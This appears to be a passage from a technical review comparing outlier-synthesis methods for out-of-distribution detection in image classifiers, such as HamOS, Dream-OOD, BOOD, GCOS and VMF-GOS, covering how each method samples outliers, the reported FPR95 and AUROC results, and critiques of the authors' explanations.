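An outlier sampler needs a starting point, a way of moving away from it, and a rule for stopping or discarding the result. NPOS starts from remote embeddings, adds noise of equal size in every direction and keeps the candidates furthest from the class. HamOS, which Li and Zhang compared with NPOS, changes all three. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) and *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also turn the finished vectors into images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS; Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) and *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) return to describing each class by a few fitted parameters.

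| Method | Starting point | Movement | Stopping or rejection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPOS | Embedding far from the rest of its class | Gaussian noise | Furthest candidates win | Vector |
| HamOS | Midpoint between two classes | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Barrier around the classes | Vector |
| Dream-OOD | As in NPOS, in a text-aligned space | Gaussian noise | As in NPOS | Image |
| BOOD | Embedding near a decision boundary | Classifier's gradient | Fixed number of steps past the boundary | Image |
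| GCOS | Class mean | Direction of low variance | Range of distances from held-out data | Vector |
| VMF-GOS | Mean direction of the class | Random perpendicular direction | Ring around the class | Vector |

### Chains between neighbouring classes

Li and Zhang argue that NPOS outliers bunch together and so give the network too little to learn from. Their method, HamOS, instead produces chains of outliers that start in the space between classes, with each outlier made from the one before.

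For each class u, HamOS takes the four classes whose prototypes are closest. For each such class v, a chain starts at the midpoint on the unit sphere:

b = (μ_u + μ_v) / |μ_u + μ_v|

The sampler measures how OOD-like a point z is by its average k-NN distance to the two classes:

P(z) = [ r_k(z; class u) + r_k(z; class v) ] / 2

On CIFAR, k is 200 and each class has 1,000 stored embeddings. On ImageNet-1K, k and the number of stored embeddings per class are both 100, so the k-th nearest neighbour is the furthest one stored.

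Suppose the two prototypes are perpendicular and the embeddings lie 35° from their own prototype, as they roughly do after HamOS training. The midpoint is then about 0.92 from typical members of both classes. The centre of class u is 0.60 from its own members and 1.41 from those of class v, for an average of 1.01. P is therefore higher at the centre of a class than halfway between the classes. A sampler guided only towards large P could enter the ID data, so HamOS needs a separate barrier.

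### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws points from a distribution by imitating a ball that rolls without friction over a landscape. In HamOS the height of the landscape is U(z) = −log P(z), so OOD-like places are low. In each round, the sampler gives the ball a random push, follows it for a fixed time and records where it ends up. With position z and momentum q, the ball obeys

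dz/dt = q and dq/dt = −∇U(z)

Its total energy, H = U(z) + |q|²/2, stays constant along the exact path. A program follows the path in short steps and makes small errors, so it accepts the end point with probability

min(1, exp(H_old − H_new))

HMC's acceptance probability is close to 1 if its steps are short enough. A random walk ignores the slope of the probability density, so its long jumps often land in unlikely places and are rejected. It usually has to make short jumps, which makes successive points similar. HMC can move far in one round and still have nearly every point accepted.

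HamOS moves each sample along the surface of the unit sphere. Each chain runs for five rounds of three steps and produces one outlier per round, so four chains per class give 20 outliers. NPOS generates 400 per class in the same experiments.

The barrier uses a kernel density estimate for each class, with a kernel proportional to exp(2 z · z_i) centred on every stored embedding z_i. HamOS rejects a new point if its highest class density is more than about 10% above that of the starting midpoint. With the angles above, a chain can come only about 5° closer to either class along the line between them. The kernel is so wide that the density estimate barely reflects the shape of a class. The barrier therefore in effect limits the angle to the class centre, although HamOS, like NPOS, measures distances without a parametric model.

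HamOS trains with ordinary cross-entropy, CIDER's two losses and a loss on the outliers with weight 0.1. The outlier loss should make an outlier's softmax probabilities over the prototypes equal. (The printed loss lacks the minus sign this requires.)

### How far the chains travel

The printed settings imply surprisingly long moves. The momentum is a standard normal vector in 128 dimensions, so its length is about 11.3. With a step size of 0.1, each step turns the point by about 65°, and a round of three steps turns it by about 194°. The first outlier would lie nearly opposite the midpoint on the sphere, and the second would be most of the way back to the midpoint.

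U would hardly bend this path. With the same angles, P varies by a factor of less than two over the whole sphere, so U varies by less than 0.7, while the energy of the push is about 64. A chain run to convergence would give almost uniformly random directions, nearly perpendicular to every class.

This doesn't match Li and Zhang's description of outliers gradually becoming more OOD-like, so their program may scale the push down. With a step size of 0.01, the point would turn by only about 19° per round. At that step size, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 12.29%, against 10.48% at the default. Like NPOS, HamOS seems to tolerate a tenfold change in how far its outliers move.

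Changing the starting point also seems to raise FPR95 by only a point or two, although Li and Zhang conclude that the midpoints are essential. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the midpoints, FPR95 rose to 11.83%. In 128 dimensions, that noise has a length of about 2.3, enough to turn a vector of length 1 by about 66°.

### Results and the case for diversity

On CIFAR-10, HamOS had an FPR95 of 10.48 ± 0.76%, 3.9 percentage points below NPOS. The paper's headline figure of 27.17% is this gap as a share of NPOS's FPR95. HamOS's FPR95 was 46.68 ± 1.44% on CIFAR-100, three points below CIDER, the next best method, and 44.59% on ImageNet-1K, about one point below PALM.

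HamOS's advantage over NPOS on CIFAR-10 depends on the test score. With Mahalanobis distance instead of k-NN distance, NPOS had 13.10% and HamOS 13.29%. On near-OOD data, HamOS had the lowest FPR95 for CIFAR-10, at 25.14%, but for CIFAR-100 it averaged 62.3%, worse than plain softmax confidence at 57.83%.

The comparison of samplers is the most direct evidence for HMC:

| Sampler | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | Time per batch | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | Time per batch |
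|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers (CIDER) | 16.28% | – | 49.64% | – |
| Random walk | 18.90% | 0.96 ms | 50.05% | 3.24 ms |
| HMC, one step per round | 11.06% | 9.06 ms | 47.83% | 29.80 ms |
| HMC, three steps per round | 10.48% | 34.71 ms | 46.68% | 287.48 ms |

Outliers from the random walk worked no better than using no outliers. HMC with a single step, also called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, got most of the benefit in a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10 and a tenth on CIFAR-100. The differences between one and three steps are within the variation between runs, so the faster single-step version looks like the better choice.

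Even the full version is practical on small datasets, since 35 ms per batch adds about 14 seconds to a pass through CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, synthesis took 3.6 seconds per batch. At a batch size of 256, that adds about five hours per pass, or about four days over 20 epochs.

Li and Zhang attribute the gain to more diverse outliers. They show that HamOS outliers cover a wider range of OOD scores than those of VOS and NPOS, but none of their experiments changes diversity alone. Switching from a random walk to HMC changes how far the outliers travel as well as how varied they are. Lengthening the chains from one round to five lowers FPR95 from 13.83% to 10.48% on CIFAR-10, but also produces five times as many outliers.

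One of their tests counts against diversity as the explanation. It paired each class with only its nearest neighbour instead of its four nearest, which should make the outliers less varied and also cuts their number to a quarter. FPR95 was 10.66%, practically the same as with four neighbours.

Some of the gain may come from HamOS's cross-entropy loss, which CIDER lacked in this comparison, rather than from the outliers. With the outlier weight cut to a tenth of its default, HamOS still had an FPR95 of 12.92%, compared with CIDER's 16.28%. A run with the weight at zero would show how much the extra loss contributes. Still, adding HamOS lowered FPR95 with all four training losses that Li and Zhang tried, including plain cross-entropy, where it fell from 28.46% to 21.21%, so the outliers probably do help, though it remains unclear why.

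### Turning outliers into images

Unlike a vector in feature space, an outlier image passes through the whole network, so training on it changes the encoder directly. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, also produce much better images than the GANs used in earlier attempts.

*Dream the Impossible* introduces Dream-OOD, which generates outlier images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder so that each image's embedding lies close to the text embedding of its class name. It then selects embeddings with large k-NN distances and adds Gaussian noise, as NPOS does, but with a variance of 0.03. Finally, it takes a prompt such as "a picture of a beaver" and replaces the embedding of "beaver" with the synthesised outlier, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the altered prompt. The detector trains on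 100,000 such images.

Simpler ways of altering the text embedding worked less well. Mixing the embeddings of two class names usually gave ordinary pictures of known classes. Adding noise directly to a class name's embedding gave either ordinary pictures or pictures that looked nothing like the class. The image-based embeddings seem to matter because they show how much a class normally varies.

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, Dream-OOD had an FPR95 of 40.31% and an AUROC of 90.15%. Outlier exposure with 300,000 real images had 54.32% and 91.34% in the same set-up. Dream-OOD had fewer false positives at the usual threshold, but outlier exposure separated ID from OOD data slightly better overall.

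Dream-OOD's lead over NPOS on CIFAR-100 depends on one test set. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 46.68%, about six points worse than Dream-OOD. But Dream-OOD's FPR95 was only 1.10% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs. Without iSUN, Dream-OOD averages 50.1% and NPOS 45.4%. Perhaps the network detects traces of resizing, since both the generated images and this version of iSUN are larger pictures shrunk to CIFAR's size.

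NCIS, which Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila proposed in 2024, replaces the noise in Dream-OOD. As Karzanov and Detyniecki describe it, NCIS models the embeddings with a normalising flow, an invertible network that maps a complicated distribution to a simple one. A step away from the data in the simple space can then follow a curved path in the embedding space. Round Gaussian noise does not account for this curvature. In Karzanov and Detyniecki's tests on four datasets, NCIS had an average AUROC of 91.97%, compared with 85.76% for Dream-OOD.

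### Following the classifier's gradient

Liao and colleagues object that low density alone doesn't place an image near the boundary between classes, where they think outliers are most informative. BOOD therefore uses the classifier to find that boundary. It trains the same kind of text-aligned encoder as Dream-OOD and then repeats this step on every ID embedding z with class y:

z ← z + α · sign(∇ loss(z, y)), with α = 0.015

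Each step raises or lowers every coordinate by 0.015, in whichever direction increases the classification loss. BOOD counts the steps until each embedding's predicted class changes and selects the 5% with the lowest counts. It moves these across the decision boundary and two steps further, then uses Stable Diffusion to generate 100,000 images from the results. On CIFAR-100, 5% is 2,500 embeddings, so each one yields about 40 images.

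The steps are coarser than they look. The file size that Liao and colleagues report matches embeddings with 768 dimensions, which would make each step about 0.42 long. If the embeddings have length 1, BOOD locates the boundary only roughly, and the two extra steps cover a large distance. An embedding can also change predicted class without leaving the ID data, for example by moving from cat to dog. Liao and colleagues warn that too many extra steps can take an embedding into another class. Two extra steps worked best of the values from zero to five.

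| Method | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100 without Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 73.98% | 49.02% | 43.3% |
| NPOS | 46.68% | 44.00% | 55.7% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.31% | 38.76% | 33.6% |
| BOOD | 10.67% | 35.37% | 29.9% |

BOOD's lead on CIFAR-100 is very large and does not depend on iSUN. On ImageNet-100 it beats Dream-OOD by only 3.4 points. NPOS does much better than BOOD on Textures there, with an FPR95 of 8.98% against 51.88%, but far worse on plants and scenes. Generated pictures usually show an object or scene, so they may be poor training data for detecting plain textures.

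The choice of starting embeddings made a large difference on CIFAR-100. FPR95 was 44.26% instead of 10.67% when the embeddings were chosen at random and moved across the boundary in the same way. When BOOD turned the selected embeddings into images without moving them, FPR95 was 99.61% and AUROC was 7.83%. Reversing that detector's score would give an AUROC of 92.17%, so the network separated ID from OOD images well but in the wrong direction. This suggests that the detector learned something other than the distance from known classes.

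### What the generator costs and contributes

BOOD took about 16.7 hours in total and Dream-OOD about the same. Finding the outlier embeddings took BOOD six minutes, generating the images 7.5 hours and training the detector 8.5 hours. The images occupy 11.7 GB. The whole process runs only once, and the finished detector doesn't need the diffusion model.

Like CLIP, Stable Diffusion brings in outside knowledge from its training images, which VOS and NPOS lack when trained from scratch. The comparison is fair for a user who has a suitable generator, but it doesn't show that BOOD's locations in feature space are better than those of NPOS. Training on BOOD's vectors without decoding them would test that.

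A generator may also be unsuitable for specialised images, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. Karzanov and Detyniecki tested Dream-OOD on photographs of the retina, with other eye diseases as OOD data. Its FPR95 was 89.0%, compared with 81.5% for a network trained without outliers, though its AUROC was slightly higher. On photographs of industrial parts, with defective parts as OOD data, both had an FPR95 of 27.69%. NCIS reached 3.08% on the same parts, so a pre-trained generator can help with specialised images if the method chooses the generator's inputs well.

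### Moving where a class hardly varies

GCOS addresses a weakness that NPOS shares with any method that adds round noise, which ignores how a class varies. It applies principal component analysis to the stored embeddings of each class. This finds perpendicular directions and the variance of the class along each. GCOS sets aside the directions that together explain about 90% of the variance and moves outliers along the remaining ones:

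v = μ + α · w

Here μ is the class mean, w is a low-variance direction or the average of several, and the sign of the move is random.

To choose α, GCOS takes the 95th and 99th percentiles of the Mahalanobis distances of held-out ID examples, finds the values of α at which the outlier reaches these two distances, and draws α uniformly between them. Karzanov and Detyniecki borrow this use of held-out data from conformal prediction, a method for setting error rates, but claim no statistical guarantee for the training stage. The training loss pushes the energies of outliers and ID embeddings apart by a margin.

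Suppose a two-dimensional Gaussian class has a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The 95th and 99th percentiles of the Mahalanobis distance are 2.45 and 3.03, so GCOS places its outliers between 0.245 and 0.303 above or below the mean. Many real embeddings lie further from the mean than these outliers, almost all of them to the left or right. NPOS would rarely place an outlier so close to the mean, because it starts from points far from the mean and adds noise around them.

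The range of distances may be less well chosen when there are many dimensions. For a Gaussian class in 128 dimensions, the 95th percentile is about 12.5. A real embedding at that distance deviates by a little over one standard deviation in each of the 128 directions. An outlier moved along a single direction has to deviate by 12.5 standard deviations in that direction, which should make it very easy to detect. Averaging many low-variance directions spreads the deviation out, but then all the outliers of a class lie on one line through its mean at any one time. GCOS can therefore work with much less varied outliers than HamOS, which is another reason to doubt that diversity is essential.

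Karzanov and Detyniecki tested it on four problems in which the OOD images come from the same domain as the ID images. Besides the retinas and industrial parts, these were unseen dog breeds and digits with unfamiliar colours. The table gives FPR95, with average AUROC in the last column:

| Method | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Industrial parts | Retinas | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
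| No outliers | 32.50% | 80.00% | 27.69% | 81.50% | 84.64% |
| VOS | 18.50% | 5.00% | 70.77% | 80.00% | 86.21% |
| Dream-OOD | 25.50% | 80.00% | 27.69% | 89.00% | 85.76% |
| NCIS | 24.50% | 10.00% | 3.08% | 85.50% | 91.97% |
| GCOS | 1.00% | 0.00% | 23.08% | 73.00% | 93.47% |

GCOS doesn't use a generator and is best on three of the four problems, though it still classifies nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar retinal images as familiar. The test groups seem to be small, since the figures for industrial parts are all multiples of 1/65 and the others are multiples of 1/200. The gap between NCIS and GCOS on industrial parts would then be 13 images.

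The same comparison also includes scores such as the largest logit, but those rows probably come from a different set-up. The energy score is little more than a smoothed version of the largest logit, yet on dog breeds its AUROC is 88.35%, compared with 58.42% for the largest logit. The comparison does not include NPOS or HamOS.

GCOS still uses the mean and covariance of each class, which are the parameters of a Gaussian, although Karzanov and Detyniecki present it as an alternative to Gaussian models. It drops the Gaussian assumption about the tails, since it takes its cutoffs from real held-out embeddings. If a class consists of two separate clusters, like the cranes, GCOS starts from a mean in the gap between them and never surrounds either cluster.

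### A ring around classes with few images

VMF-GOS is for long-tailed data, in which some classes have far more examples than others. In the usual long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the largest class has 500 training images and the smallest has five, which is too few for k-NN distances to be very informative.

Peng and colleagues describe each class by a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which has only a mean direction μ and a concentration κ. Let t be the cosine between an embedding and μ. If κ is large, the coordinates perpendicular to μ are nearly Gaussian with variance 1/κ, and their squares sum to about 2(1 − t). Hence

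ξ = 2κ(1 − t)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. VMF-GOS draws ξ uniformly from two to three standard deviations above the mean of that distribution. It converts ξ back into t = 1 − ξ/(2κ), picks a random direction w perpendicular to μ and sets

v = t · μ + √(1 − t²) · w

Every class gets the same number of outliers, even if it has few images. The outliers serve as negative examples in a contrastive loss and as high-energy examples in a loss like the one in VOS.

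In 128 dimensions, a large class whose members lie 32° from its centre would get outliers about 37° to 39° from that centre. The spread of the class determines this distance, whereas NPOS uses the same noise variance for every class.

Five images may still be too few to estimate even two parameters. If their embeddings are as scattered as those of the large class, the estimated centre will be about 16° off. The five embeddings will also look more concentrated than the class is, because the estimated centre is their own average. With a standard estimate of κ, the outliers would lie 33° to 34° from that centre, while a new image of the class would typically be 35° away, so the ring would fall inside the region where genuine members of the class lie. Outliers there could make the detector reject images from the classes that VMF-GOS is meant to protect.

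Peng and colleagues report that, on long-tailed CIFAR, VMF-GOS outperforms methods that use large sets of real outliers. They combine it with an adjustment for class frequency and a test score that slightly perturbs each input, so the methods differ in more than the sampler.

Whether to drop an assumption therefore depends largely on how much data each class has. Using a von Mises-Fisher distribution means assuming that a class spreads equally in all directions, which is wrong for many classes but leaves little to estimate. GCOS allows a different spread in each direction but needs enough images to measure it. Nearest-neighbour distances can follow almost any shape if k is small compared with the class and the class has enough images to fill out its shape. NPOS uses a large k and compact classes, so it loses much of that flexibility. For compact classes, a fitted centre and spread would probably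 work as well, and would make the distance of the outliers easier to control.
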